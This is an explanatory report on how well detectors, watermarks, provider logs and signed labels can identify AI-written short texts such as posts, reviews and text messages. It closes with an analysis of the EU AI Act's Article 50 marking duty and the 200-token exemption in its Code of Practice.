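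The evidence on AI authorship is better for reviews than for comments or text messages. Binoculars did well on AI-written reviews of 200 tokens, but the average review is only about a quarter of that length. Pangram did well even on passages under 50 words, including reviews. In *AI Content Is Everywhere on Social Media, Especially LinkedIn*, written for Pangram, Spero (2026) calls social media much harder to study than Amazon reviews.

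The Telegram data is the closest evidence for comments on news stories, since it comes from popular news and politics channels and their discussion groups. The closest evidence for private text messages is the disaster posts, but it is indirect. These posts match text messages in length, but people write them for strangers. A text to a friend, such as "ok, see you at 7", relies on shared knowledge and often has very few likely wordings, so an error rate measured on public posts may not hold for it.

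### Estimates of how much is AI-written

Researchers and detector companies have used detectors to estimate how much social media text is AI-generated. Sun and colleagues ran the detector OSM-Det on 2.4 million texts from Medium, Quora and Reddit. On Medium, the share flagged as AI-generated rose from 1.8% in January 2022 to 37% in October 2024. On Quora, it peaked at 39% in August 2023 and fell to about 20% by autumn 2024. On Reddit, it rose only from 1.3% to about 2.5%.

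La Cava, Aiello and Tagarelli (2025), in *Machines in the Crowd?*, also found little AI text on Reddit. They applied Fast-DetectGPT with a very strict threshold to comments in 51 communities, and the highest monthly share flagged was 8.5%, in a forum for teenagers. They suggest that teenagers adopted chatbots early. But the forum's rate was high throughout a period that began in January 2022, before ChatGPT existed, so some flags may be false positives, perhaps on pasted or repetitive text.

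*Synthetic Politics* (2025) estimated that AI had generated about 1% of texts and 12% of images in X posts about a US election. A detector with a 1% false-positive rate would flag about the same share of texts even if people had written all of them. The flagged texts came from a small group of accounts, which is some evidence that they were not random errors, but a few people with an unusually formulaic style could produce the same pattern.

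LinkedIn has the highest recent shares of posts flagged as AI-generated. Spero reports that Pangram flagged one in four long posts across several platforms. On LinkedIn, the share was 41%, according to IT之家's *社交媒体超四分之一长文为AI生成，LinkedIn成重灾区* (2026), a Chinese news report on the analysis. Cui (2026), in *Scrolling through ghosts*, reports that GPTZero flagged 18% of all scanned posts since mid-July and 42% on LinkedIn. In March, GPTZero's figure for LinkedIn was about 30%, according to Bloomberg's *AI Writes Almost Half of LinkedIn Posts Despite Slop Crackdown* (2026).

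Several of these estimates leave out short texts.

| Source | Texts scored | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues | Medium articles of at least 150 characters | 37% in October 2024 |
| Sun and colleagues | Reddit comments of at least 150 characters | 2.5% in July 2024 |
| La Cava and colleagues | Reddit comments of at least 250 tokens | At most 8.5% in any community and month |
| IT之家, on Pangram's analysis | LinkedIn posts of more than 250 words | 41% in April–June 2026 |

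The cut-offs make the detectors more reliable but exclude much of what people write. The minimum of 250 tokens is more than five times the length of an average Reddit comment, and it left La Cava and colleagues with 24% of the comments they collected. *AI writing on social media is associated with greater engagement and productivity* (2026), a study of 1.4 million LinkedIn posts, scored only those with at least 50 words and so left out 29%.

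Spero also found that Pangram flagged top-level posts more often than replies, and IT之家 reports that 98% of Reddit replies were classed as human. People may use AI less when they reply. But replies tend to be shorter, so the detector may also miss more of the AI-written ones. The flagged share alone is not enough to distinguish these explanations.

### How errors create or hide AI text

The share of texts that a detector flags depends on both of its error rates:

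> flagged share = AI share × TPR + human share × FPR

Anyone who knows both rates can work backwards to the true share:

> AI share = (flagged share − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

Sun and colleagues measured a false-positive rate of 1.70% for OSM-Det on Reddit comments. At that rate, if the detector flags 2.45% of comments and catches 98% of those written by AI, then AI wrote about 0.8% of all comments. If it catches only 13%, as the best classifier did with tweets from the fine-tuned GPT-4o, then AI wrote nearly 7%. OSM-Det flagged only 1.31% of Reddit comments in January 2022, and using that as the false-positive rate raises the lower estimate from 0.8% to 1.2%.

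The Medium estimate is much more reliable. With a false-positive rate of 1.82% and the same 98% catch rate, a flagged share of 37% corresponds to a true share of nearly 37%. False positives could explain the rise only if people had started to write very differently after 2022. Pangram's stated false-positive rate of 0.01% is far too low to explain the 41% on LinkedIn. Even a rate 100 times higher would add less than one percentage point.

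The calculation can fail completely at the length of a typical post. The next table applies measured error rates to hypothetical collections of short posts. The rates for OSM-Det and Binoculars are those Zhou and Zhan found on disaster posts, using the detectors' default thresholds. The rates for GPTZero come from the test on the fine-tuned GPT-4o's tweets.

| True AI share | Flagged by OSM-Det | Flagged by Binoculars | Flagged by GPTZero |
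|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 37.8% | 1.4% | 1.0% |
| 10% | 37.9% | 1.4% | 1.0% |
| 50% | 38.4% | 1.6% | 0.8% |
| 100% | 39.0% | 1.8% | 0.5% |

OSM-Det would flag well over a third of the posts as AI-written even if people had written all of them. Binoculars would flag almost none even if all of them were AI-written. The number of posts GPTZero flagged would fall as the AI share grew. Collecting more posts would not correct the resulting estimates of the AI share, because a larger sample reduces only random error.

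The share of posts flagged as AI also depends on which posts the detector checks. The GPTZero and Pangram figures cover posts that users of their browser extensions came across, and feeds show popular posts to more people. In the study of LinkedIn posts, AI use was associated with higher engagement, so AI posts may be more common in feeds than among all posts. But on Medium, Sun and colleagues found that flagged articles received about half as many likes as the others.

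Estimates also differ in what they count as AI writing. OSM-Det's training data labelled human posts as AI-generated if a model had polished them, so its figures include some posts that people drafted themselves. *Governance of AI-Generated Content* (2026) examined the policies of 27 social media platforms and found that terms such as "AI-generated" and "AI-assisted" often had no clear or consistent definition. The art site Pixiv uses a narrower definition than OSM-Det and counts a work as AI-generated only if AI did all or most of the production.

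Researchers can measure the false-positive rate by scoring posts from before ChatGPT, as the LinkedIn study did with 109,355 posts from 2012 to 2022. The share of AI posts caught is much harder to measure. Dawkins and colleagues point out that collecting real AI posts from social media would require identifying them first, which is the problem detectors are supposed to solve.

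## Evidence from beyond the single message

An account's other posts, a provider's records or a sender's registered name can provide evidence that the text of one short message does not. Some of this evidence can establish who runs an account, or how much of a collection is AI-written, without establishing whether AI wrote any particular message.

### Adding up an account's posts

Pooling means combining the evidence from several messages before judging their source. The averaging detector in the earlier worked example needed 298 tokens to catch 80% of machine text at a false-positive rate of 1%. An account that writes 40-token posts, the length of the message to Annie, passes that total with its eighth post.

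If a model wrote only half of the posts, the average separation from human text halves, so the required length quadruples to about 1,190 tokens, or 30 posts. In general, the number of posts needed grows by a factor of 1/f², where f is the share a model wrote.

| Share of posts written by a model | Posts of 40 tokens needed, roughly |
|---|---|
| 100% | 8 |
| 50% | 30 |
| 25% | 120 |
| 10% | 745 |

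The calculation for eight posts assumes that they all come from one source, that they are independent of each other, and that the operator knows which posts belong together.

The first assumption fails when someone uses a model only occasionally or buys an old account with thousands of human posts. A detector could look for a few unusually suspicious scores instead of averaging them all. Xie, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Debiasing Watermarks for Large Language Models via Maximal Coupling*, studied a test of this kind, called higher criticism, on a variant of the green-list watermark. They proved that in very long texts it can detect watermarks too weak and sparse for a sum of scores to detect. But in their experiments the sum was more robust, especially on short texts.

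The more dangerous assumption is that an account's posts are independent. Random variation in word choice averages out over many posts, but a person's style does not. Suppose human writers' long-run average scores vary with a standard deviation of 0.1, and the averages for human and machine text are 0.25 apart. An operator who ignores the differences between writers and aims for a 1% false-positive rate would wrongly flag about 8% of human accounts with eight posts, 20% of those with 30 posts and 31% of those with 100. The error grows because the operator moves the threshold closer to the human average as posts accumulate, while the differences between writers stay the same size.

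The remedy is to calibrate on whole human accounts instead of separate posts. Even then, pooling can reach a limit. If human writers' average scores had a standard deviation of 0.125, a threshold that flagged no more than 1% of these writers would have to be at least 0.29 above the human average. Machine text averages only 0.25 above it, so the detector would miss most machine-written accounts however many posts it pooled.

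The third assumption fails when a campaign runs a thousand accounts that each post once. It also fails for many scam texts, because the recipient has never heard from the number before.

Pooling short posts is also not equivalent to having one long text, because a log-likelihood detector scores each post without context from earlier ones. Its per-token separation therefore stays as small as in Janga and Zhan's ten-token passages, and it would need about 600 ten-token posts for 80% power at a 5% false-positive rate.

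### Tests on real accounts

Trokhymovych and colleagues tested pooling on the Twitter bots that were identifiable by the chatbot boilerplate they had posted. They averaged each detector's scores over all of an account's messages.

| Detector | AUROC, single message | AUROC, whole account |
|---|---|---|
| mBERT classifier trained on the imitations | 0.720 | 0.989 |
| RoBERTa classifier trained on the imitations | 0.714 | 0.972 |
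| OSM-Det | 0.620 | 0.861 |
| Binoculars | 0.550 | 0.688 |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 0.543 | 0.672 |

With 20 messages from each account, the classifier based on mBERT, a multilingual relative of RoBERTa, had an AUROC of about 0.97. If the scores are normally distributed with equal variance in both groups, it would detect about 63% of the bot accounts at a 1% false-positive rate, compared with 7% from a single message. Twenty fully independent messages would have given an AUROC above 0.99. The measured AUROC is what about ten independent messages would give, so roughly half of the evidence was redundant.

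This is the best evidence that combining short posts can give a usable verdict, but the bots were easy to detect. The test also compared bot accounts with human accounts, so it does not measure how well averaging works on a person who uses AI to write every second post. Trokhymovych and colleagues advise against automated bans and want a human to review any punishment.

### Estimating a share without judging any message

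A platform may want to know how much of its text is AI-written without needing to know which posts are. Survey researchers solved a similar problem in the 1960s with a method called randomized response. Each respondent secretly tosses a coin before answering an embarrassing question. On heads, they answer truthfully, and on tails, they toss again and let the second toss decide between "yes" and "no". Researchers can't tell whether a particular "yes" is truthful or random, but they can estimate the overall share. If 300 of 1,000 people say "yes", about 250 of those answers came from the second toss. The other 50 came from the 500 or so people who answered truthfully, so the true share is about 10%.

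Han and Hashimoto (2026), in *Reconciling Privacy with Provenance for Language Model Watermarks*, built a watermark on this principle. It gives one color to a whole reply instead of one to each token:

1. The model drafts a complete reply.
2. The software hashes the reply with a secret key, which makes it green or red with equal probability.
3. The software sends a green reply at once. It sends a red one with a probability of 37%, and otherwise has the model write a new draft.

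About 73% of marked replies are then green, compared with 50% of all other text. If 10% of a platform's messages carry the mark, finding that a message is green raises the chance that it is marked from 10% to only 14%. But the platform can still estimate the share of marked messages in a large collection:

> marked share = (green share − 0.5) / (0.731 − 0.5)

If 1,139 of 2,000 messages are green, the estimate is 30%.

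Han and Hashimoto tested this on collections of 2,000 web texts, each cut to 50 tokens. The average estimate was within about 0.4 percentage points of the true share. But the middle 90% of estimates typically spanned about seven points either way, so a true share of 10% could easily come out as 3% or 17%. A setting that makes about 95% of marked replies green narrowed the range to three points either way, but each message then reveals more about its author.

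A larger collection reduces this random error but not the errors caused by repeated or predictable text. The color depends only on the words, so every copy of "Happy birthday!" has the same color. If that greeting makes up 20% of a collection, the estimate will be 43 points too high if the greeting is green and 43 points too low if it is red. Counting each distinct text once would remove this error. It would not help with marked replies that have only one likely wording, because a new draft would contain the same words in the same color. Editing also weakens the method, because changing a single word gives the whole message a new random color.

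The privacy protection also weakens when someone pools an account's messages. By the same kind of calculation as before, about 45 posts per account would be enough to identify 80% of the users who generate everything they post, while wrongly flagging 1% of the others. Han and Hashimoto acknowledge that their guarantee does not cover unlimited replies to one user.

Estimating the AI-generated share of a collection does not require a watermark. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025) estimates this share for the collection as a whole instead of classifying each document. A much simplified version could use a single word. If the word appears in 1% of human posts, 5% of AI posts, and 2% of this month's posts, then AI wrote about a quarter of this month's posts. This works only if people have not started using the word more and if the AI posts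 used for comparison resemble the ones on the platform. The second condition is hard to meet when a campaign uses a private model.

### The share of watermarked tokens

Providers already use watermarks that mark individual tokens. In principle, an analyst with the key could pool a million short posts into one long sequence and estimate what share of its tokens carries the mark. Li, Wen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Optimal Estimation of Watermark Proportions in Hybrid AI-Human Texts* that a signal can be detectable in the aggregate even when nobody could locate its parts.

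They also proved that, for a green-list watermark, color counts alone are not enough to recover the share of the text that the model wrote. Suppose 60% of the tokens are green, when human text would have 50%. The model may have written all of the text with a weak bias toward green, or half of it with a bias strong enough to make 70% of its tokens green.

The Gumbel watermark provides more information per token, because the key assigns each token a number between 0 and 1 instead of a color. In human text, 10% of these numbers are below 0.1, compared with only 1% in marked text where the model chose evenly between two words each time. The lowest numbers therefore come almost entirely from unmarked tokens, so counting them shows how much of the text is unmarked.

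This method works poorly when words are predictable. When the model is 98% certain of each token, over 9% of the marked tokens have numbers below 0.1, nearly as many as in human text. An ordinary survey needs four times as many answers to halve its error, but Chai and Wang (2026), in *Sample Complexities of Estimating Gumbel–Max Watermark Proportions*, found that the number of tokens their estimator needs to halve its guaranteed error depends on the model's highest certainty about any token.

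| Highest probability of any next token | Increase in tokens needed to halve the error |
|---|---|
| 50% | 6 times |
| 90% | 35 times |
| 98% | 2,300 times |

Chai and Wang also proved that no method using only these numbers can avoid this kind of growth. If every token is certain, there is no mark to measure, so the share cannot be estimated.

A detector can also use the numbers that the key assigns to all the words the model did not choose. Halving the error then takes only four times as many tokens, but the number of tokens needed to begin with grows exponentially with the size of the vocabulary. If the model's certainty is at most 90%, that number includes a factor of 10 for a vocabulary of two words and 10 billion for a vocabulary of 11. Real models have vocabularies of tens of thousands of tokens or more, so this guarantee has little practical use.

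These are worst-case results for an analyst who knows nothing else about the text. Li and colleagues get much better accuracy by using a reference sample of fully marked text with a similar mix of free and predictable words. Chai and Wang object that such samples are rarely available. A provider could generate them, but it would have to imitate real user requests. Even a perfect estimate would cover only one provider's text, and only the marks that survived editing.

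### Searching a provider's logs

A provider could also log every reply and check suspicious texts against the log. *Paraphrasing evades detectors of AI-generated text, but retrieval is an effective defense* (Krishna, Song and colleagues, 2023) proposed this as a way to catch rewritten text. A search program flags a text if its closest match in the log is similar enough. In a log of 15 million replies, searching by shared words found 97% of rewritten book passages and 80% of rewritten Wikipedia passages at a false-positive rate of 1%.

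Those passages had at least 50 tokens. When Krishna and colleagues cut the rewritten passages to 20 words and searched a log of two million, they found fewer than a quarter of them. The share they found rose quickly with length and began to level off at around 50.

Any unedited reply will match an entry in the log, but a match doesn't prove that a short message came from the model. Suppose one reply in ten million is exactly "Thanks, see you then!" A log of a billion replies contains about 100 copies, so anyone who types those words gets a perfect match. Krishna and colleagues suggest searching only the period when the message was probably written, which reduces these false matches. But if the billion replies cover a month, a single day still contains about three copies.

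A match in the logs is strong evidence only if a person would be unlikely to write the same words independently. A match for the message to Annie would be fairly strong evidence, because the name, the time and the mention of soup make a coincidence unlikely. Most of those details would come from the user's request, so they carry little or no watermark. Log search could therefore be much more powerful than a watermark for short messages with specific content.

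An exact match with a chatbot's reply doesn't prove that the chatbot wrote the message. If someone wrote the whole message and asked the chatbot to check it for mistakes, the reply may contain exactly the same words. The provider would have to read the request as well to tell the difference. Krishna and colleagues raise a similar problem with famous texts that a model can recite, such as the Gettysburg Address. They suggest also searching the training data and treating any text found in both the data and the model's replies as memorized. Under that rule, nearly every common greeting would be impossible to attribute.

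Research since 2023 has tested the limits of log search more than it has extended them. According to *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection*, five rounds of rewriting can reduce its accuracy by 75%, although by then the text may have lost its original meaning. *Findings of the Counter Turing Test* (2026) still lists stored replies as an effective defense against rewriting. A test with billions of replies would require a provider's own log, and no provider appears to have published one.

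The search covers only one provider's replies, and it misses everything people generate with open-weight models on their own computers. This is a bigger obstacle than storage. Krishna and colleagues estimated that a month of ChatGPT's replies in 2023 would take up five terabytes, about as much as a portable hard disk holds.

Logging poses a much greater privacy risk than watermarking. Anthropic's watermark contains nothing that identifies a user, but a log contains what people asked a model to write about their health, work and families. Even a search service that answers only "yes" or "no" can leak this information. Someone who suspects that a colleague used a chatbot to write a resignation message could try likely wordings until one matched. Short messages are easier to guess because they have fewer plausible versions.

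Krishna and colleagues propose limiting access to trusted users, such as teachers, and capping the number of searches. Deleting old replies would protect people better, but messages could no longer be matched to the deleted replies.

### Labels attached to a message

A label can work at any length because it doesn't rely on the words as evidence. When Claude produces an image file of a supported type, Anthropic attaches a cryptographically signed note recording that Claude made or processed it. The note follows C2PA, an open standard that camera makers also use. Claude's text gets only the watermark because free-form text has no file or container to hold a note.

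A social network, however, stores an author and a time with every post, and it could add a field for a signed statement from the AI provider. A messaging protocol could carry the same field alongside the text. This statement could be as reliable a label for a one-word reply as for an essay.

Short messages are often identical, so if the provider signs only the word "Yes", anyone can copy the signature and attach it to a "Yes" that a person typed. To prevent this, the signature would also have to cover the account and the time, which would reveal to the platform exactly who used a model and when. People who wanted to avoid the label could still retype the message or paste it into another app without the signature. A missing label would therefore be weak evidence that a person wrote the text, and a label that users add themselves depends on their honesty.

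### Who sent the text message

Knowing who sent a suspicious text message is often more useful than knowing who or what wrote it. A fraudster can make a text appear under a bank's name, and some phones then display it in the same thread as the bank's real messages. Since January 2023, Singapore has required organizations that send texts under a name to register that name, and texts from unregistered names arrive labeled "Likely-SCAM". Australia passed a law for a similar register in 2024.

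A register of this kind helps identify who sent a message, but it does not show whether a person or an AI wrote it. It also does not stop scams sent from ordinary phone numbers.

A detector could use a verified name to identify which messages belong together and pool them. This would hardly help with a bank's messages, because a template sent to a million customers provides only as much evidence as a single message.

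## Rules that require AI text to be marked and detectable

Since August 2026, EU law has required AI providers to mark the text their systems generate and make it detectable. The law sets no minimum length, but several of the largest providers have signed a code of practice that exempts text under 200 tokens from watermarking. Nearly all text messages, and most posts and comments, are shorter than that.

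### What the AI Act requires

Article 50(2) of the EU AI Act, one of the Act's transparency rules, requires providers to ensure that their AI systems' output is "marked in a machine-readable format and detectable as artificially generated or manipulated". Providers are the companies and other bodies that put an AI system on the EU market under their own name. Their technical methods must also be reliable, robust, effective and interoperable "as far as this is technically feasible", given the type of content, the cost and the state of the art.

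The European Commission (2026) explained the four requirements in guidelines published in July. A method is effective if it lets people distinguish a system's output from other content, and reliable if it accurately identifies unaltered output. It is robust if it still works after ordinary editing or a deliberate attack, and interoperable if detection works across different providers' systems. A provider does not have to use a method that nobody has developed yet, and experimental research does not necessarily count as the state of the art.

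None of these definitions includes an error rate, so a regulator who learns that a detector finds half of all marked texts has no figure to compare that with. *Watermarking Large Language Models in Europe* (2025) had already described the four requirements as hard to turn into measurable tests, because watermarks differ so much from one another.

Article 50 has applied since 2 August 2026. Systems on the market before then had until 2 December 2026 to meet the marking and detection duty, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*. National authorities do most of the enforcement, and fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover.

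Providers can show compliance by following the Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content, which independent experts published on 10 June 2026. Signing is voluntary, and the European Commission counted about 190 signatories by the end of July. The Commission has judged the Code adequate, so signatories can rely on its measures, while other companies have to show that their own methods are good enough.

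Signatories also have until 2 February 2027 to make their watermark detectors interoperable. Anyone checking a text now has to guess which company's model may have written it. The Code lets providers solve this with a shared detector, a standard way to query many detectors at once, or a "signpost", which is a publicly readable mark that identifies the right detector.

### How the exemption became a fixed line

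The experts changed their approach to short text twice in six months. In December 2025, the *First Draft Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2025) required a watermark in all output but listed very short texts as an open question. The experts were concerned that marking such texts would make them much worse or less useful, and they asked for advice on possible thresholds.

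The *Second Draft Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, March 2026) exempted very short text if a watermark could not meet the Code's reliability requirements. Under the draft, providers would have measured false positives and misses at different text lengths and levels of entropy. The draft also changed the reason for the exemption from text quality to detector accuracy.

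The final *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, by Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, replaced an earlier test with a 200-token threshold. The law firm Freshfields lists the threshold among the changes from the second draft.

| Version | Watermark in very short text | Logging of outputs |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Required, with possible exceptions under discussion | Required where other marks are deficient |
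| March 2026 | Not required if it fails the reliability test | Optional |
| June 2026 | Not required below 200 tokens | Optional, and insufficient alone |

Under the March test, a provider with a weak watermark could have claimed the exemption for longer texts than a provider with a strong one. The fixed 200-token threshold removes this reward for weak watermarks, and a regulator can apply it without running experiments.

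But the line does not account for entropy, which affects detection as much as length does. Anthropic gives the example of a sentence that names Isaac Newton's most famous work as "Principia", where the only correct next word is "Mathematica". A 250-token answer made of such facts may carry almost no mark despite being over the line, while a 150-token poem under it could be easier to detect. The final Code also dropped the word "entropy" from its list of things that providers must vary in their accuracy tests.

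### What counts as very short

The Code's glossary defines very short text as text "so short that in many cases it cannot be watermarked" with even basic reliability. The experts judged that the methods available in June 2026 could reach basic reliability at 200 tokens. They expect this threshold to fall as methods improve, but until then any text shorter than 200 tokens counts as very short.

The glossary does not define "basic". At 200 tokens and a false-positive rate of 1%, the public version of SynthID-Text caught 39% of marked passages, and OpenAI's textGrain caught about 80% of marked passages on psychology. Both rates could count as basic reliability, but a detector that misses about three in five marked texts is of little use to someone checking a single text.

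The line could fall only if watermarks improved. By the averaging formula, the average separation between marked and unmarked tokens would have to be 1.4 times as large for a detector to do as well on 100 tokens as it now does on 200, and 2.2 times as large for it to do as well on 40, the length of the message to Annie. A provider could achieve part of that increase by distorting the model's word choices more, or by giving predictable tokens less weight in the detector. Neither change would help with a reply that has only one likely wording.

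According to the European Commission's question-and-answer page *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, the EU's AI Office will review the Code at least every two years, so the first review is due by mid-2028. The glossary doesn't specify who decides before then that a new method is good enough to lower the threshold.

It also doesn't specify which tokenizer to use for the count. Polish takes between 2.2 and 3.7 tokens per word, depending on the tokenizer, so a 70-word Polish review could be 154 tokens for one provider and 259 for another. Only the first provider could leave the review unmarked.

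The exemption covers only the watermark. If a chatbot exports a 40-token note as a Word document or PDF, the Code requires the file's metadata to include a signed record that AI generated the content. Text in a chat window has no file metadata, so a short chat reply can comply with the Code without any mark.

The 200-token threshold may have little effect on which texts get a watermark, because the software marks each token as the model generates it, before anyone knows how long the reply will be. A provider could start marking at token 201, but a 300-token reply would then have only 100 marked tokens. Marking every token from the start is simpler, and Anthropic does this.

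### Accuracy tests, expert access and logs

Measure 3.2 of the Code requires providers to test how accurately they detect their own marks. They must test unaltered text first, then report how accuracy changes with length, size, diversity and meaning. The Code sets no minimum accuracy, and providers may use internal benchmarks until recognised ones exist. Authorities can request documentation and access to the detector, but the Code doesn't require providers to publish their error rates.

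The glossary connects "error rate" with the chance of wrongly classifying content as AI-generated, which is the false-positive rate. A detector that never flags anything would have a perfect score on that measure, and some watermark detectors flag almost nothing on very short text. Since Measure 3.2 also covers accuracy in detecting the mark, a regulator could reasonably insist on seeing the share of marked texts missed at each length. The March draft required that figure more clearly.

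For images, audio and video that the public may see, the Code requires a detector that the public can use. For watermarks in free-form text, it lets providers restrict access to verified experts with a legitimate need, such as regulators, police, journalists, fact-checkers and researchers, but the restriction should end once more reliable methods are established. The stated reason is that weak detectors may give misleading results, which is sensible because a false flag easily becomes an accusation.

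The restriction is hard to reconcile with the Commission's own guidelines, which require providers to make detection available to "the persons potentially exposed to the content". The person exposed to a suspicious text message is its recipient, who is unlikely to qualify as an expert.

The investor Bill Gurley also objected to private detectors, arguing that if only Anthropic can read its mark, the company becomes "judge, jury, and prosecutor", according to The Next Web's *An AI-written article needs no label. Your proofread email gets one* (2026). Giving outside experts access partly answers this objection because they can check a verdict independently of the company's staff, but they still have to rely on the company's detector.

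Logging could in principle help detect text below 200 tokens, because a provider can search its stored replies for distinctive messages that are too short to carry a detectable watermark. The December draft would probably have required logging for such messages. The final Code makes it optional, and logging alone does not count as compliance. The Code gives no detailed reason but lists privacy, security, scale and cost as concerns. Short text usually has no working watermark, so each provider has to decide whether logging is worth the loss of privacy.

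### Text that needs no mark at any length

The Code's exemption is separate from the limits of Article 50(2) itself. In its guidelines, the European Commission places several kinds of output outside the article altogether:

- short sequences of numbers, symbols or letters, such as single words, image captions, alternative text for images and labels on buttons
- source code, including comments that belong to it
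- messages that one machine sends to another and no person sees
- intermediate material in closed production processes, such as film-making

The guidelines give no length for a "short sequence". A one-word chatbot reply seems not to be covered by the law, while a 40-token message is covered but exempt from the Code's watermark. A provider that has not signed the Code can therefore ignore the one-word reply, but for the 40-token message it has to show that no feasible method would have worked.

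Light editing is also exempt. If a person writes a message and an assistant only corrects the spelling, the provider does not have to mark it. The Commission's examples of exempt editing also include minor stylistic polishing and translation. Providers must mark summaries, as well as paraphrases that change the style, structure and meaning.

The software watermarks whatever the model writes, so it cannot make these distinctions. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) warned press offices that using Claude to clean up or translate a human draft could leave an AI signature on it. A grammar check usually leaves too little of the watermark to detect, but The Next Web points out that the model chooses every word of a translation. A 400-word translated press release could therefore test positive even though the law does not require it to be marked.

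### A message, a post, a comment, a review and a trimmed answer

The watermark requirement depends on what the provider's system produced, but the requirement for a visible label depends on who publishes the text and why. Article 50(4) requires deployers, meaning those who use an AI system other than for personal purposes, to label AI text published to inform the public on matters of public interest. No label is required if a person has reviewed the text and someone holds editorial responsibility for it.

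| AI-written text | Tokens | Watermark required by the Code | Visible label required |
|---|---|---|---|
| The message to Annie | 40 | No | No |
| Full post on X | 70 | No | Only from a deployer, on a matter of public interest, without human review |
| Average Reddit comment | 46 | No | As for the post |
| Average Amazon review | 53 | No | Not from an ordinary customer |
| 300-token answer, trimmed before posting | 60 | Yes, in the original answer | As for the post |

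The message to Annie needs no label because private correspondence does not count as published. Under the guidelines, messages to a small closed group on a messaging app do not count as published either.

A post of any length can need a label. The Commission's example is an AI-generated storm warning on a weather institute's social media profile. A private person who generated the same warning and posted it from a personal account would not need to label it, because personal use does not make someone a deployer. Someone who regularly earns money from posting does count as a deployer.

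Comments rarely meet the conditions for mandatory labelling. The guidelines exclude short texts that communicate no substantive knowledge, opinion or fact, such as "Great point!" A lobbying firm that generates hundreds of comments on a proposed tax would probably have to label them, unless somebody reviewed them and took responsibility. People who run astroturfing campaigns don't intend to label their comments or to review and take responsibility for them.

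Most reviews are also well under the threshold, though enthusiastic reviewers can exceed it. Three-quarters of the phone-accessory reviews described earlier were under 133 tokens. If a customer has a chatbot write a 250-token review, the text will be watermarked if the provider follows the Code, but the customer has no duty to tell readers that a chatbot wrote it.

The trimmed answer complies with the Code but would probably go undetected. The provider marked all 300 tokens, and a detector that performs as well as textGrain does on psychology texts would find the mark in roughly nine out of ten such answers. If the user keeps only 60 tokens, the averaging formula gives a detection rate of about 28%. The Code requires providers to test their watermarks against deletions and similar changes, but it does not require a mark to survive this much trimming. It also requires providers' terms of use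 to forbid tampering with metadata, but not to forbid shortening a text.

Conversely, a user could request three passages of 100 tokens and paste them together into a 300-token article. A provider that used the exemption would not have had to watermark any of it.

### What providers have done

Anthropic has signed the Code as a provider of both models and systems. Claude models launched in the EU since 2 August mark their text from the start, and the company says it will add marking to older models. Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI have also signed the section for providers, according to Search Engine Journal.

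In mid-August, The Next Web reported that only Anthropic had begun marking text for the European rules. OpenAI announced a text watermark in October. Anthropic told Business Insider in August that it would release a free detection service for anyone to use, but its detector is now open only to eligible organisations, as the Code permits. When The Next Web's report came out, Anthropic had not published the detector's rates of false positives or misses. Those rates, broken down by text length, would show how well the watermark works below 200 tokens.

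### The argument from marking to knowing

People who support watermarking want readers to be able to tell where a text came from. That hope depends on five premises:

1. Providers mark the text their models write.
2. The mark survives until someone checks the text.
3. A detector finds the mark and makes few errors.
4. Someone who needs to know runs the detector.
5. A missing mark is evidence that a person wrote the text.

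Providers can follow the Code and still leave a 40-token message unmarked. Anthropic's decision to mark everything helps, but many people run open-weight models on their own computers, where they can leave out the watermark. Anyone running a covert campaign has good reason to do the same.

A watermark survives copying and pasting, but a few edits to a short message can remove much of the evidence for it. If the watermark's random numbers depend on the previous three tokens, replacing one token spoils its own score and those of the next three. Five scattered replacements can therefore spoil 20 scores, half of those in the message to Annie. If the detector catches 18% of such messages unedited, as estimated earlier for textGrain, it would catch about 5% after these edits.

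If the provider keeps false positives rare, the detector would miss at least four in five marked messages of this length, even if nobody edits them.

Interoperability could make short AI texts even harder to detect. Suppose a shared service runs the detectors of six providers, each with a false-positive rate of 1%. If their errors are independent, the service will wrongly flag about 6% of human texts. To bring the combined rate back to 1%, each detector would need a false-positive rate of about 0.17%. A detector that had caught 80% of 200-token AI texts would then catch about 59%, and its detection rate on 40-token texts would fall from 18% to 6%. A mark identifying the provider would avoid the need to run all six detectors, but it would have to fit into the same few words as the watermark.

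Few people will check short messages, because recipients may have no access to the detector and the experts who do have access seldom see private messages. Social platforms could check posts automatically, but the Code does not include them in its examples of expert users. It only encourages providers to make their detectors available within platforms.

A missing mark is the weakest evidence about whether AI wrote a text. Suppose AI wrote half of a collection of texts, and a detector flags 1% of unmarked texts, 18% of marked texts that are 40 tokens long, and 95% of marked texts that are 400 tokens long. The table gives the chance that AI wrote a text the detector did not flag.

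| Length | If all AI text carries the mark | If half of AI text carries the mark |
|---|---|---|
| 40 tokens | 45% | 48% |
| 400 tokens | 5% | 34% |

At 40 tokens, a missing watermark barely changes the original 50% probability that a person wrote the text. At 400 tokens, it would be strong evidence of human authorship if every model marked its text, but it is weak evidence if many do not. Short length is therefore only part of the problem, and better watermarking would not make a missing mark reliable evidence while unmarked models remain available.

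Finding a mark is more informative than not finding one. If all AI messages carry the mark and AI wrote half of the 40-token messages, about 95% of flags would be correct. If AI wrote a tenth of them, about two-thirds would be correct. Detectors should therefore occasionally identify a marked short message, but this does not justify using them to separate AI messages from human ones.

### How far the replies succeed

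The law does not require every message to be detectable. Article 50(2) requires methods to be reliable only as far as is feasible, and the Code exempts the lengths at which watermarks work worst. The United Nations University notes that Anthropic also describes very short passages as having "too little text for a reliable signal". Defenders of the law therefore have a good defence against the charge that it demands the impossible, but they must also accept that it provides no means of detection for most everyday messages.

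The article's wording also leaves some legal doubt. The sentence requiring outputs to be marked and detectable does not mention feasibility, which appears in the next sentence, on the quality of technical methods. A strict court could therefore conclude that the duty to mark applies even where good detection is impossible. This is unlikely to affect signatories of the Code soon, because the Commission has approved it, but the Code states that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

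Some parts of Article 50 of the EU AI Act need no detector. Article 50(1) requires providers to design chatbots so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. If a shop's chatbot answers "Yes, until 6 pm", the customer should already know that no person wrote it. The notice works for a five-token reply because it comes with the conversation instead of being embedded in the text. The label on public-interest text works at any length for the same reason.

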